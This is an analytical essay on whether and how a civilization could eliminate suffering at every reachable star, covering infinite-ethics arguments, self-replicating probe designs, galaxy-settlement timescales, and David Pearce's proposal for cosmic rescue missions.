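Under the counting goal, each visit gains the same amount only if the stars are alike. Suppose 1,000 promising stars each have a 0.0091 chance of being bad, and the other 9,000 each have a chance of 0.0001. The expected total is still ten. If the civilization visits the promising stars first, each of those visits gains 0.0091 and each later visit gains 0.0001. If a visit must gain more than 0.0005 to be worthwhile, the counting civilization would stop after the first 1,000 stars, leaving 0.9 expected bad sites among the rest. It would have visited all 10,000 if the stars were identical. A civilization that can tell from a distance which stars are promising may therefore leave most of them alone, unless even a very small gain makes a visit worthwhile.

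Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because stars obey the same laws of nature. Whether suffering creatures exist at one star may depend on how easily life arises anywhere. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no star is bad, and a 10 percent chance that each star has a 0.01 probability of being bad. The average probability per star is still 0.001, and the expected number of bad sites is still ten. But the initial chance that there are no bad sites is now about 90 percent, rather than 1 in 22,000.

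Visits also provide evidence about other stars. After 300 visits without a bad site, the chance that bad sites are common falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the expected gain from putting the next star right falls from 0.001 to about 0.00005. After 1,000 such visits, the civilization can be more than 99.999 percent sure that no bad sites remain. But if it finds even one, it knows that about one star in a hundred is bad, and the expected gain from each further visit is 0.01. With linked stars, a sample can therefore show whether the work is necessary, but not which unvisited stars are bad.

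Bad sites might also spread. If every neglected site founds another before anyone arrives, a late visitor has to deal with two bad sites that an early visit would have prevented. Even the counting goal then favours speed, and visited stars may need guarding.

### Bad sites beyond reach

The calculation so far assumes that the civilization can reach every bad site. Let q be the probability that no bad site exists beyond its reach. The all-or-nothing goal then succeeds with probability q(1 − p)^(N − n), and the gain from each visit is multiplied by q. If 10,000 stars of the same kind are out of reach, q is 0.000045. The civilization can still raise its chance of success by a factor of 22,000, but only from about 2 in a billion to 0.000045. If visits had no cost, it would still make them all. With a fixed cost c per visit, the programme is worthwhile only if c is below about 5 billionths.

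If suffering certainly exists out of reach, q is zero and the goal gives no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything else the civilization cares about, however slightly, will determine what it does. In an infinite universe, there may well be such suffering. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) points out that, on the influential inflationary theory of cosmology, the universe contains infinitely many near-perfect duplicates of any local physical phenomenon, with probability 1. Those would include every instance of suffering on Earth.

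If the number of unreachable bad sites, B, is finite, those sites don't change the value of a visit under the counting goal. The expected total is (N − n)p + B, so each visit still lowers it by p. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) defines this property, called "separability", for populations: X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y, so whatever the two sides share cancels. The counting goal is separable in this sense, but the all-or-nothing goal is not. Jeffrey Sanford Russell states the general idea as the principle that far-off events should have no strange influence on which option is best.

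The squared goal is not separable either, but unreachable bad sites have the opposite effect on it. With 1,000 of them, the first visit gains about 2.02 and the last about 2.00. The unreachable sites make each visit far more valuable, and returns barely diminish, just as they do when a gently bending curve becomes nearly straight in a crowded universe.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-separable views behave like this when the unaffected background population is large enough. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks populations by their average welfare. Suppose there are 10 billion people with welfare 1, and a civilization can either raise them all to 2 or create n new people with welfare 1.5. If no one else exists, the first option gives the higher average however large n is, so settling more stars is never better than making this improvement at home. With a large enough background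 population, average utilitarianism ranks the options the same way as a view that adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds the background average. If that average is 0, creating new people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion.

Their results do not help the all-or-nothing goal. As they note, every view trivially converges on one that never ranks any population above another. This matters little for most views, because they also converge on something more informative. But when the background contains suffering, the all-or-nothing goal provides only the trivial ranking.

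### Infinitely many bad sites

If B is infinite, even the counting goal has a problem, because ten fewer bad sites still leaves infinitely many. Bostrom set out this problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), and it applies to any view that adds up value across the whole universe. The simplest number system for infinite worlds adds only plus infinity and minus infinity to the ordinary numbers. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) observes that on this scale, no finite difference anyone makes to the world changes its value.

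A civilization could still have a reason to help if it doubts that total suffering is infinite. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the total is infinite whatever it does, and gives a 1 percent chance to the total being finite. A rescue makes no difference to the total in the infinite case and reduces it in the finite one. The rescue is therefore better by the principle of stochastic dominance, even though both options have an expected value of minus infinity. But this reason to help depends on the universe being finite, which is an odd reason for ending suffering.

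A better repair, which Tarsney and Wilkinson call Sum of Differences, subtracts the value at each place in one outcome from the value at the same place in the other and adds up the results. Suppose suffering at a row of planets is 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on if the civilization visits the first planet, and 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on if it does not. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so visiting removes one unit of suffering. A counting civilization can therefore ignore everything it cannot affect and value each star as if the universe were finite.

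The same approach works under uncertainty, where Tarsney and Wilkinson compare the probabilities of each level of value at each place. An action may alter distant events in ways nobody can predict. For example, after the stars have burnt out, random fluctuations might occasionally produce conscious brains, and present actions might affect which ones appear. But if the probabilities at each of these places are the same whatever the agent does, the places cancel too.

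The method gives no answer in some cases where an action has foreseeable effects on infinitely many places. A civilization might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. If its choice only made infinitely many suffering creatures more likely to exist, the sum would still give a clear answer, because all the differences would have the same sign. But suppose the choice is between a future in which suffering at successive places is 2, 6, 2, 6, … and one in which it is 3, 4, 3, 4, …. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2, …, and their sum depends on the order in which they are added. In clearer cases, Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that even a small change in the probability of an infinite improvement outweighs any finite consideration. The value of one more star would then depend almost entirely on whether reaching it changed such a probability.

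*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) keeps totals by using the hyperreal numbers, which add many different infinite values to the ordinary numbers and preserve familiar arithmetic. An endless row of 1s adds up to an infinite number, ω, and changing the first 1 to a 0 makes the total ω − 1, so a visit lowers the total by a definite amount. But the totals depend on where one starts counting. In three dimensions, the method adds up the contents of ever larger spheres around a chosen centre, and Ord acknowledges that physical space does not seem to have a privileged centre. He also notes that his method ranks outcomes no more fully than existing methods of comparison do, unless one makes an arbitrary mathematical choice that nobody can fully specify. Place-by-place comparison is enough to decide whether to visit one more star.

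### The price of restricting the goal

That repair doesn't work for an all-or-nothing goal, because such a goal doesn't give each place a separate value that could cancel out. Instead, its scope has to be narrowed to "no suffering anywhere that we can affect". If that region contains no suffering that is already past help, q no longer matters, and the earlier formula for the chance of success applies again.

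The new boundary creates problems because galaxies keep slipping out of reach as space expands. If the boundary moves with them, a civilization can achieve its goal by waiting until the last suffering planet is too far away to help, which is as good by this standard as rescuing it. If the boundary is fixed at the start, the goal can never be achieved once a single suffering planet slips away before a probe arrives. Comparing outcomes place by place avoids both problems, because it counts against delay any planet that suffers as a result but would otherwise have been rescued. The boundary also differs between civilizations, so two in different galaxies could both want "no suffering anywhere that we can affect" and have different goals.

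Some agents go further and value only the difference they make themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) examines this attitude and argues that combining a concern for one's own difference with aversion to risk can lead to "collective defeat", where the result is worse if everyone acts on such preferences. In a talk on the paper, Greaves says that concentrating on what one can control is fine in itself, but that it is a mistake to assume this always leads to the same choices as wanting the world to be better.

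Suppose 1,000 civilizations each choose between clearing one bad site for certain and taking an independent 50 percent chance of clearing three. If each cares only about clearing at least one, they all take the certain option and clear 1,000 in total. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have cleared between 1,300 and 1,700.

A restricted goal need not be selfish or timid, and people had some restricted goals long before they had theories about infinity. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* describes a man who learns that the universe contains infinitely many girls exactly like his upset daughter. If he thought that morality meant increasing total happiness, he might conclude that comforting her achieved nothing. But he cares far more about his own daughter than about the others, and helping only one member of an infinite population does not frustrate him.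 His concern for her does not depend on the total, so it still gives him a reason to comfort her in an infinite universe, but no motive to visit the other girls.

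## What presence at every reachable star requires

So far, a visit has meant a single event that uses a fixed amount of resources, in which a probe arrives, finds whatever is wrong and fixes it permanently. A real civilization would have to decide how much of this to spend resources on. It could look at a star once, intervene there once, or leave something there to guard it.

### Looking, intervening and guarding

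A probe that only flies past a star needs instruments and a transmitter but no means of stopping, so it can be very light. However, it has little time to look. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross a region as wide as the Earth's orbit in less than three hours and pass an Earth-sized planet in under half a second. That might be enough to photograph a city, but not to find out what lives under several kilometres of ice. A thorough search requires a heavier probe that can brake, land and stay for years. Even that probe can detect only what is there at the time. The Earth was about 4.5 billion years old before it had a technological species, so a planet that is barren when the probe arrives may have inhabitants later.

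To intervene at a star, a probe must stop there and have the equipment for the task. Switching off an abandoned machine might take one robot, while changing the lives of all the animals on a planet would take an industry. If the civilization is willing to wait for that industry to grow, the probe can bring just a small factory that mines an asteroid and builds the rest.

A guard needs all of this, plus power, repairs and a purpose that doesn't change with age. Ord expects new stars to keep forming for between 1 trillion and 100 trillion years, and the smallest red dwarfs to burn for trillions. A guard would therefore have to operate for at least seventy times the present age of the universe to last as long as stars could warm a planet.

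Astronomers call a probe that waits and watches a Bracewell probe, after Ronald Bracewell, who proposed the idea in 1960. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that a civilization could combine such probes with self-replicating ones, which spread faster.

### Six hours of sunlight

The best-known plan for reaching other galaxies is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). The plan uses machines that nobody has built, but only if known physics permits them and nature or an existing design suggests they could work. In particular, it assumes that self-replication and full automation are possible.

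To generate power, the plan has machines take Mercury apart and turn half of it into mirrors and other collectors orbiting the Sun. The first square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mining, and the new collectors power more mining, so the growth is exponential. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. The collectors deliver a third of the Sun's output to electromagnetic guns, which turn half of that energy into the probes' motion.

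A probe carries no fuel for speeding up because the guns that launch it stay behind. It carries fuel for braking and a "replicator" that lands on an asteroid and starts to build. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can grow into a large tree that runs on sunlight and produces more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, which would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

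They work out three versions, with different engines for braking:

| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Range (billion light years) | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

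With the 500-tonne replicator, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the same power supply, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

Every probe flies straight to its own galaxy, since a coasting probe needs no more energy to reach a far galaxy than a near one. On arrival, the replicator builds a new set of collectors and launches probes to nearly every star in that galaxy at once. Two or three generations of machines are enough to reach every star within range. Earlier writers mostly imagined a wave of settlement that moves from star to star and refuels at each.

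### The region within range

Ord estimates that the affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in total. A craft travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the radius, so the number of galaxies within range is proportional to the cube of the speed. About 2.5 billion galaxies are within range at half the speed of light, and about 20 million at a tenth.

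Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for half light speed is much lower, mainly because their probes coast. As space expands, a coasting craft loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, and Ord calculates that this can cut its range by up to half. Craft that stopped to refuel and speed up again would regain most of that range.

About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years loses 2 percent, and a billion years loses 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group are left. Ord concludes that there is little cause to rush, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. This reasoning makes sense for a maximizer and for an agent that counts bad sites, but it may not for an agent with an all-or-nothing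 goal, because a single bad site in one of the three lost galaxies would defeat that goal.

Reaching the galaxies takes far longer than launching the probes. Within 30 billion years, probes travelling at a constant speed reach half of the galaxies they can ever reach. They reach 90 percent within 60 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. Stars will still be burning at nearly all of these destinations, but many will be stars that do not exist yet.

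The newest model of spreading between galaxies, in Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), has only three parameters: how often a self-spreading technology arises, how fast it travels and when the first one could have started. If such technologies travelled at a tenth of light speed and could arise from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one for every million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Kipping deliberately leaves the machinery unspecified and treats the takeover of a galaxy as instantaneous. The model therefore shows how far a working probe would get, but does not test whether Armstrong and Sandberg's probe would work.

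### Covering one galaxy

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, modelled settlers spreading from star to star while the stars themselves drift. Crossing the Milky Way takes about 100,000 years if the ships approach the speed of light. If the ships are slow or can make only short trips, it takes at most about 300 million years, because the drifting stars carry the settlements along. Filling the galaxy, rather than just crossing it, would take about 36 doublings to go from one settled system to 100 billion. Ten billion years would be enough if each doubling took no more than about 270 million years.

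Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's calculation that self-replicating probes would need between 4 million and 300 million years. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) describes a much slower scenario that allows 2 billion years, half of them spent waiting for suitable stars to drift closer, so that trips of no more than 10 light years are enough to settle every red dwarf system. Newman and Sagan sometimes got times longer than the age of the Galaxy, but their settlers moved on only when a planet had become crowded, a constraint that would not apply to a machine.

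Most of these models describe settlement, and settlers can be selective. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, for example, assume that only some fraction of systems are worth settling. A civilization that wants something to exist nowhere cannot skip a system just because it would make a poor home.

In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated exploration instead. Their probes set out through a box of 200,000 stars at about the speed of Voyager 1, roughly 0.003 percent of the speed of light. A probe that stopped at each star and never copied itself took around 10 billion years to visit them all. If each probe released a copy at every star, the fleet needed 5 to 10 million years. Probes that never stopped, and picked up speed by swinging around each star, finished in about a million years. Scaled up very roughly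 to the whole Galaxy, these times become about 100 million years for the stopping fleet and about 10 million for the non-stopping one. The faster figure covers only observation, because a probe that doesn't stop can't repair or guard anything.

The simulation makes some optimistic assumptions. Copying takes no time, every probe instantly knows where all the others are going, and the stars are more than twice as close together as those near the Sun. Even so, visiting the last 1 percent of the stars added about 40 percent to the stopping fleet's time and nearly tripled the other fleet's. Part of the delay comes from a programming fault that let a distant probe claim a star when another probe was closer. Nicholson and Forgan therefore base their estimates for the Galaxy on 99 percent coverage. That would satisfy most explorers, but it leaves out a billion stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. The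 last visits matter most to a none-anywhere goal, because it is all-or-nothing, and they may also take the longest.

### Dust, brakes and copies

Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of their design are intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets. At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, the most they expect a probe to survive. They assume the probe folds up to expose only one square centimetre to the dust. On the way to the farthest galaxies, it would then meet an average of about 3.4 dangerous grains. The chance of meeting none is e^−3.4, or about 1 in 31, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy.

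The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the expected number of grain collisions, so small errors in that estimate matter a great deal. With ten times as much dust, one success at the farthest galaxies would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even leaving the Local Group would then become problematic, but by their formula, one success at a tenth of the distance to the farthest galaxies would still take only about 31 probes.

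A wider probe hits more dust, and a cross-section of one square centimetre is very narrow. A 5-kilogram probe as dense as iron would have to be more than 6 metres long. Armstrong and Sandberg appear to use the same cross-section for the heavier probes, which would make 35 tonnes of iron stretch for 44 kilometres. Real probes of that mass would need shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield that flies ahead and a magnetic field that deflects what gets past it, but they leave both out of the design. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies, so they suggest that the long flights might have to start from staging points outside the Milky Way.

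A rocket slows down by throwing mass forwards, and the mass it needs rises exponentially with the ratio of the speed it has to lose to the speed of its exhaust. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light with a fission engine takes 31 tonnes, about a million times the payload. If the exhaust were 10 percent slower, it would take about 145 tonnes. A fission engine also probably couldn't keep working as the craft shrank towards 30 grams, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel. The craft might be able to slow down without a rocket, either by using a magnetic sail that drags against the target galaxy's magnetic field or by coasting until the expansion of space has taken away most of its speed. Coasting to a near stop takes an extremely long time.

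The dispute about copying goes back to 1983, when Sagan and Newman argued that a sensible civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because a faulty copy might pass on its faults and become dangerous. Tipler thought engineers could protect a design much better than evolution protects genes. Nicholson and Forgan agree that mutation is a concern but doubt that it would deter every civilization. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail.

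That is the right test for whether probes will spread, but a civilization with a none-anywhere goal also needs them to keep doing their job. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a changed purpose, which its descendants inherit. After three generations, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, about 0.3 percent of the probes in a galaxy would have the wrong purpose, or 300 million out of 100 billion. After 36 generations of doubling, the share would be 3.5 percent, or 3.5 billion. A maximizer might accept this as a small loss, but a civilization that wanted no suffering anywhere would have put unreliable machines at hundreds of millions of stars, and some of those machines might cause suffering themselves.

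### A tonne at every star

If the probes do work, they need very little matter. Placing one tonne at each of a galaxy's 100 billion stars would take 10¹⁴ kilograms, about one 60-billionth of the Earth's mass (about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms). A rocky asteroid less than 5 kilometres across would contain enough material.

A civilization at the Sun would also need only a modest amount of energy to send each of these stars a one-tonne payload at a tenth of the speed of light. Braking with Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine would add about 2.3 tonnes to each probe, so the whole fleet would need about 1.5 × 10²⁹ joules. Their collectors and guns would deliver that in roughly 40 minutes. The flights would take up to about a million years. The civilization would need factories able to build 100 billion probes, but the probes wouldn't have to copy themselves.

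The same tonne per star, across all the stars in the affectable universe, adds up to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ kilograms. That is roughly between a sixth of the Earth's mass and 17 times the Earth's mass, gathered from 20 billion galaxies.

A maximizer would have a presence at the same stars, but it would try to use as much of each star's mass as it could. The average star has about half the mass of the Sun, or 10³⁰ kilograms. The guard takes a tonne, which is smaller by a factor of 10²⁷. So the amount a civilization consumes is almost independent of the number of stars it visits, and a goal that requires complete coverage may require hardly any resources.

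### What raises the bill

The figure of one tonne is a guess. If every outpost had Freitas's 500-tonne factory, all the factories in a galaxy would still have less than a hundred-millionth of the Earth's mass. Large interventions could use much more material than the outposts themselves. Suppose one star in a million has a problem so serious that solving it uses up a planet as massive as Mercury. Solving all of these problems would use 100,000 planets, which together have about 5,500 times the mass of the Earth but less than a trillionth of the mass of the Galaxy's stars.

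Guarding a star takes little energy, because an outpost that runs on a kilowatt could draw its power from even the faintest star. Keeping the outpost's purpose unchanged is harder. Suppose an outpost rebuilds itself every thousand years for a trillion years. It can recycle its own material, but it must copy its design and instructions a billion times. To keep the risk of a corrupted purpose below 1 percent, the chance of an uncorrected error must be below one in 100 billion per rebuild. Even a 1 percent risk would mean that about a billion outposts eventually go wrong in a galaxy with 100 billion of them. Guards would presumably keep several copies of their instructions and compare them, and neighbours could check one another. Armstrong and Sandberg think that the right system of backups could keep such probes in place indefinitely. Guarding a galaxy for a trillion years still requires far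 more copying than spreading across it.

The resources needed for defence have no obvious limit, because they depend on the strength of the attacker. A guard at every star can stop a hostile project while it is still small, which takes fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg give this as one reason for spreading early. They imagine "police probes" that leave a galaxy alone except to prevent unauthorized changes. But a one-tonne outpost would be useless against a rival that already commands the full output of many stars. A civilization that expected such a rival might have to build up its own industry at every star. It would then use resources much as a maximizer does, even though it didn't want them for their own sake.

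### Telescopes and signals as substitutes

A civilization might hope to avoid most of these journeys by using telescopes at home. A wider telescope can show finer detail. It would have to be about 58,000 kilometres wide, more than four times the diameter of the Earth, to make out objects a kilometre across in visible light on a planet 10 light years away. At 50,000 light years, it would have to be nearly as wide as the Earth's orbit. A civilization that can take Mercury apart could perhaps spread an array of mirrors over such a distance. It could then map the surfaces of a great many planets and find cities, forests and large machines.

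A telescope receives only the light that leaves a planet's surface and atmosphere, and an ocean beneath kilometres of ice barely affects that light. Even in the Solar System, the best evidence for oceans inside the moons Europa and Enceladus came from spacecraft that flew past them, and it does not reveal whether anything lives there. Computation is even harder to detect. A computer gives off the same heat whether it is forecasting the weather or running a mind in pain, and a small computer's heat would be lost in the glare of its star. At greater distances, even huge projects disappear. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that we would notice if collectors completely enclosed one star in a distant galaxy.

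An observer also sees a star on the far side of the Galaxy as it was tens of thousands of years ago, a delay longer than all of recorded human history. Ord describes a stricter limit for galaxies outside the Local Group. However long observers wait at home, they can see only the early part of such a galaxy's history, up to the moment it passes out of reach. Events there appear to slow down and dim as they approach that moment, which observers never see.

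Telescopes are therefore useful for deciding where to go first. They can detect planets with obvious life or industry and rule out large disturbances, but they cannot show that nothing is hidden around a star that looks quiet.

Signals travel faster than any probe and don't have to decelerate, but they are useful only where a receiver can already understand them and act on them. A civilization could send advice, warnings or instructions for building a machine to another technological species, if that species was listening at the right time. Nicholson and Forgan mention this timing problem, along with the energy needed for a strong enough signal, as reasons why Bracewell proposed probes. A signal cannot help animals on a planet without technology or disarm an abandoned weapon. Its best use is probably to carry reports and new instructions between outposts that probes have already built.

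### Why outposts must decide for themselves

Even that use has severe limits. An outpost 1,000 light years away that asks for instructions waits 2,000 years for the answer. The wait could be well over 100,000 years from the far side of the Galaxy, and about 5 million from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. A probe might discover a kind of creature that its makers never imagined and be unable to tell whether it is suffering. Thousands of generations may suffer while the probe waits for a ruling, but if it acts at once, it may make a mistake that nobody can correct in time.

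Ord shows that a probe moving at almost the speed of light can send a final report home from at most 8.2 billion light years away, half the radius of the affectable universe. That region contains about 2 billion of the 20 billion affectable galaxies. At half the speed of light, even with stops to keep up its speed, a probe can report from at most 5.5 billion light years away, which leaves out 26 of every 27 affectable galaxies. A civilization can therefore act in many places without learning what happened there. This matters much more if it wants to know that no threat remains than if it only wants suffering to end.

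The inhabitants of nearby groups of galaxies can still exchange hundreds of messages before the expansion of space separates them, and Ord thinks they could use the time to keep their aims in harmony. After that, each group will be isolated for trillions of years.

So a probe has to leave home with everything it needs to interpret its goal, including what counts as a bad site, how sure it must be before it acts, and when it may revise a decision. If the civilization that sent it later finds a mistake in the instructions, it can send a correction at the speed of light. The correction will catch up with a slower probe unless the expansion of space carries the probe out of reach first, but it may arrive long after the probe has acted.

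## The goal of no suffering anywhere

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed sending probes with a goal of this sort on "cosmic rescue missions" to find suffering on other planets and end it. His manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, calls on humanity to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel it. His fullest case for extending the project beyond Earth is in *Objections*, a collection of replies to critics on his website, HedWeb. He returned to the subject in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (Pearce, 2025), a talk at a London conference on AI and animals.

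### Pearce's argument

The reply answers Tom Murcko, a critic who accepted for the sake of argument that a duty to abolish suffering would require humanity to spread through the universe as fast as it could, but argued that the effort would probably be pointless. If there are millions of other intelligent species, some are almost certainly more advanced than humans. Any of these that share the goal can pursue it better without us, and we can't stop the others from doing what they want. Pearce disputes the assumption that there are millions of such species. Astronomers have found no sign of them, so he tentatively concludes that no spacefaring civilization exists within a few billion light years, and that any rescue in that region is up to us.

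His own argument runs:

1. Suffering matters wherever it occurs.
2. Creatures within reach may be suffering, and may be as unable to help themselves as nearly all animals on Earth.
3. Probes could reach them and end their suffering.
4. So there is a presumptive duty to go, which holds unless something weightier counts against it.

Pearce compares this duty to the duty to save a drowning toddler. Nobody lets a child drown just because the child might become the grandfather of another Hitler. He thinks the duty binds any utilitarian, and suspects that it also follows from many views that condemn only "unnecessary" suffering.

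He also says that abolishing suffering on Earth would in effect discharge the duty if people could be confident that Earth held the only life within reach, or that life elsewhere was at most minimally sentient microbes. They could then retreat into "private nirvanas". Pearce's reason for leaving is therefore the same as the compassionate civilization's.

The claim that probes could get there is the easiest to accept. Pearce expects covering a single galaxy to take millions or tens of millions of years, which agrees with most models of settlement and exploration. In the 2025 talk, he dismisses human spaceflight as unrealistic and leaves the work to AI.

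### A cosmic end to suffering without spacecraft

The goal of ending suffering throughout the universe predates space travel. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann held that a single unconscious will underlies everything that exists. He argued that willing always brings more pain than pleasure, so the best attainable state is painlessness. His goal therefore reaches its maximum at zero suffering and applies to the whole universe.

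Hartmann wanted a "cosmic-universal negation of will", after which nothing would exist. He saw no use in human extinction, because if people died out by giving up sex, the world would return to its state before the first human, and the will would create a similar creature at the next opportunity. The universal negation would require more than half of the active spirit in the universe to be concentrated in humanity, or in the part of humanity that understood the misery of existence. Those people would also need communications good enough for them to decide at the same moment to stop willing. If humanity proved incapable of this, the inhabitants of a planet around another star might manage it long after the Earth had frozen.

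Hartmann's goal has universal scope, but he thought it could be achieved from one planet because he believed that every sufferer is an expression of the same will, which one collective act could extinguish. If creatures on different planets instead suffer separately, somebody has to go to each planet to end their suffering.

### Whether anyone is there

People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the Galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the usual practice of entering one best guess for each factor is badly misleading. In their illustration, nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilization, so a galaxy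 of 100 billion stars should have about 100, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to take any value in its range, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21 percent.

They then put realistic ranges into the Drake equation itself and update the result on different kinds of evidence that nobody is there:

| Evidence taken into account | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
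|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No sign that anyone ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

These figures are for detectable civilizations, but Pearce's missions are meant for creatures with no technology. Animals lived on Earth for more than 500 million years before humans built a radio, so planets with animals could be far more common than detectable civilizations.

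Most of the uncertainty is about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues use a distribution with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. On that distribution alone, there is about a 52 percent chance that life arises on more than one habitable planet in a thousand, and about a 33 percent chance that it arises on fewer than one in 10²², which would probably leave the reachable universe empty apart from Earth. The remaining 15 percent or so lies between those rates, so a sample of a few thousand planets would be very informative. But if all of them were barren, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of life elsewhere among 10²² planets.

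The lack of detected signals from other civilizations lowers these chances, but how much depends on how often life develops intelligence. Sandberg and colleagues assume that intelligence develops on between one in a thousand and all of the planets with life. If so, a universe full of animals would also contain many civilizations, and the lack of signals is evidence against both. If intelligence is much rarer than that, there could be animals on a great many planets and no civilization to send a signal.

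The universe is probably empty, but that may not matter much to an agent that minimizes expected suffering, which could still have a reason to look for other civilizations. Under the least favourable update in the table, the median number of civilizations per galaxy is about 10⁻³⁴, but the mean is 0.072 because there is a small chance that civilizations are common. If the 20 billion affectable galaxies resemble ours, the expected number of civilizations among them is about 1.4 billion, even though the most likely number is zero.

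### Recognizing suffering

A probe that found living things would have to work out whether they suffer. For animals on Earth, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Five questions about wild animal suffering* lists three kinds of evidence: shared evolutionary history, similar neural structures and behaviour typical of pain. Unless life spread between the stars, an alien animal shares no ancestors with us, and its nervous system might look nothing like ours. Behaviour might then be the only evidence left, and it is weak by itself, because an engineer can build a robot that recoils from damage and presumably feels nothing.

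Pearce gives general reasons to expect pain elsewhere. He thinks that early life anywhere must be based on carbon and probably needs liquid water. Once life evolves bodies that can move, pleasure and pain are an efficient way to guide their behavior, so natural selection will plausibly produce both again. This makes it more likely that some aliens suffer, but a probe could not use it to determine whether a particular creature does.

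Pearce's theory of consciousness makes the difficulty worse. He holds that digital computers can never have unified conscious minds, so the rescuers would be "digital zombies" with no experience of suffering. They would need a physical signature of suffering that instruments could detect. Pearce asks in the talk what that signature might be, and nobody has yet found one.

One response is to act without certainty. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's principle that doubt about whether animals are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious threats to their welfare. This is reasonable when a mistake does little damage, as with curing a disease in a creature that turns out to feel nothing. The principle offers less support for rebuilding a biosphere, where a mistake could do far more damage.

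Suppose 1,000 planets have animals, the animals on 100 of them suffer, and the probes' test is wrong 1 percent of the time in either direction. On average, the probes miss one planet that needs help and interfere with nine that don't. The compassionate civilization counts suffering, so it loses only 1 percent of the possible gain by missing one planet. How much the other mistakes matter depends on what the probes do on those nine planets.

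### Changing a living planet

Even on Earth, nobody knows how to end the suffering of wild animals. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) start from a condition they find throughout the literature, that an intervention is justified only if we are sufficiently confident it will not make matters worse. They argue that large-scale interventions do not meet this condition, now or in the foreseeable future.

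Delon and Purves first consider the philosopher Kyle Johannsen's plan for species that produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die. In one study of wall lizards, only 48 of 194 young reached maturity. Johannsen hopes to lower the birth rates of such species with gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to pass to nearly all of an animal's descendants. Delon and Purves point out that a species with fewer young is more vulnerable to disease and environmental change, and that its predators may starve. Johannsen would feed the predators specially engineered plants, but well-fed cats still hunt, and the new plants might crowd out the food of the prey. Pearce's plan to turn predators into plant-eaters raises similar problems. When many species are treated at once, the side effects can also combine.

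Life on another planet would also have unfamiliar biology. Existing gene-editing tools work on DNA, which it may not have, and gene drives spread only through sexual reproduction. Pearce hopes that life elsewhere has evolved similarly enough to life on Earth for the same blueprint to apply.

In other respects, a probe might have an easier task. Some of the obstacles that Delon and Purves describe are specific to present-day Earth, including climate change, public indifference and the unpredictability of human politics. They say we lack models that reliably predict how an intervention would affect ecosystems and the well-being of the animals in them. A probe could spend ten thousand years building such models, although the animals would go on suffering in the meantime.

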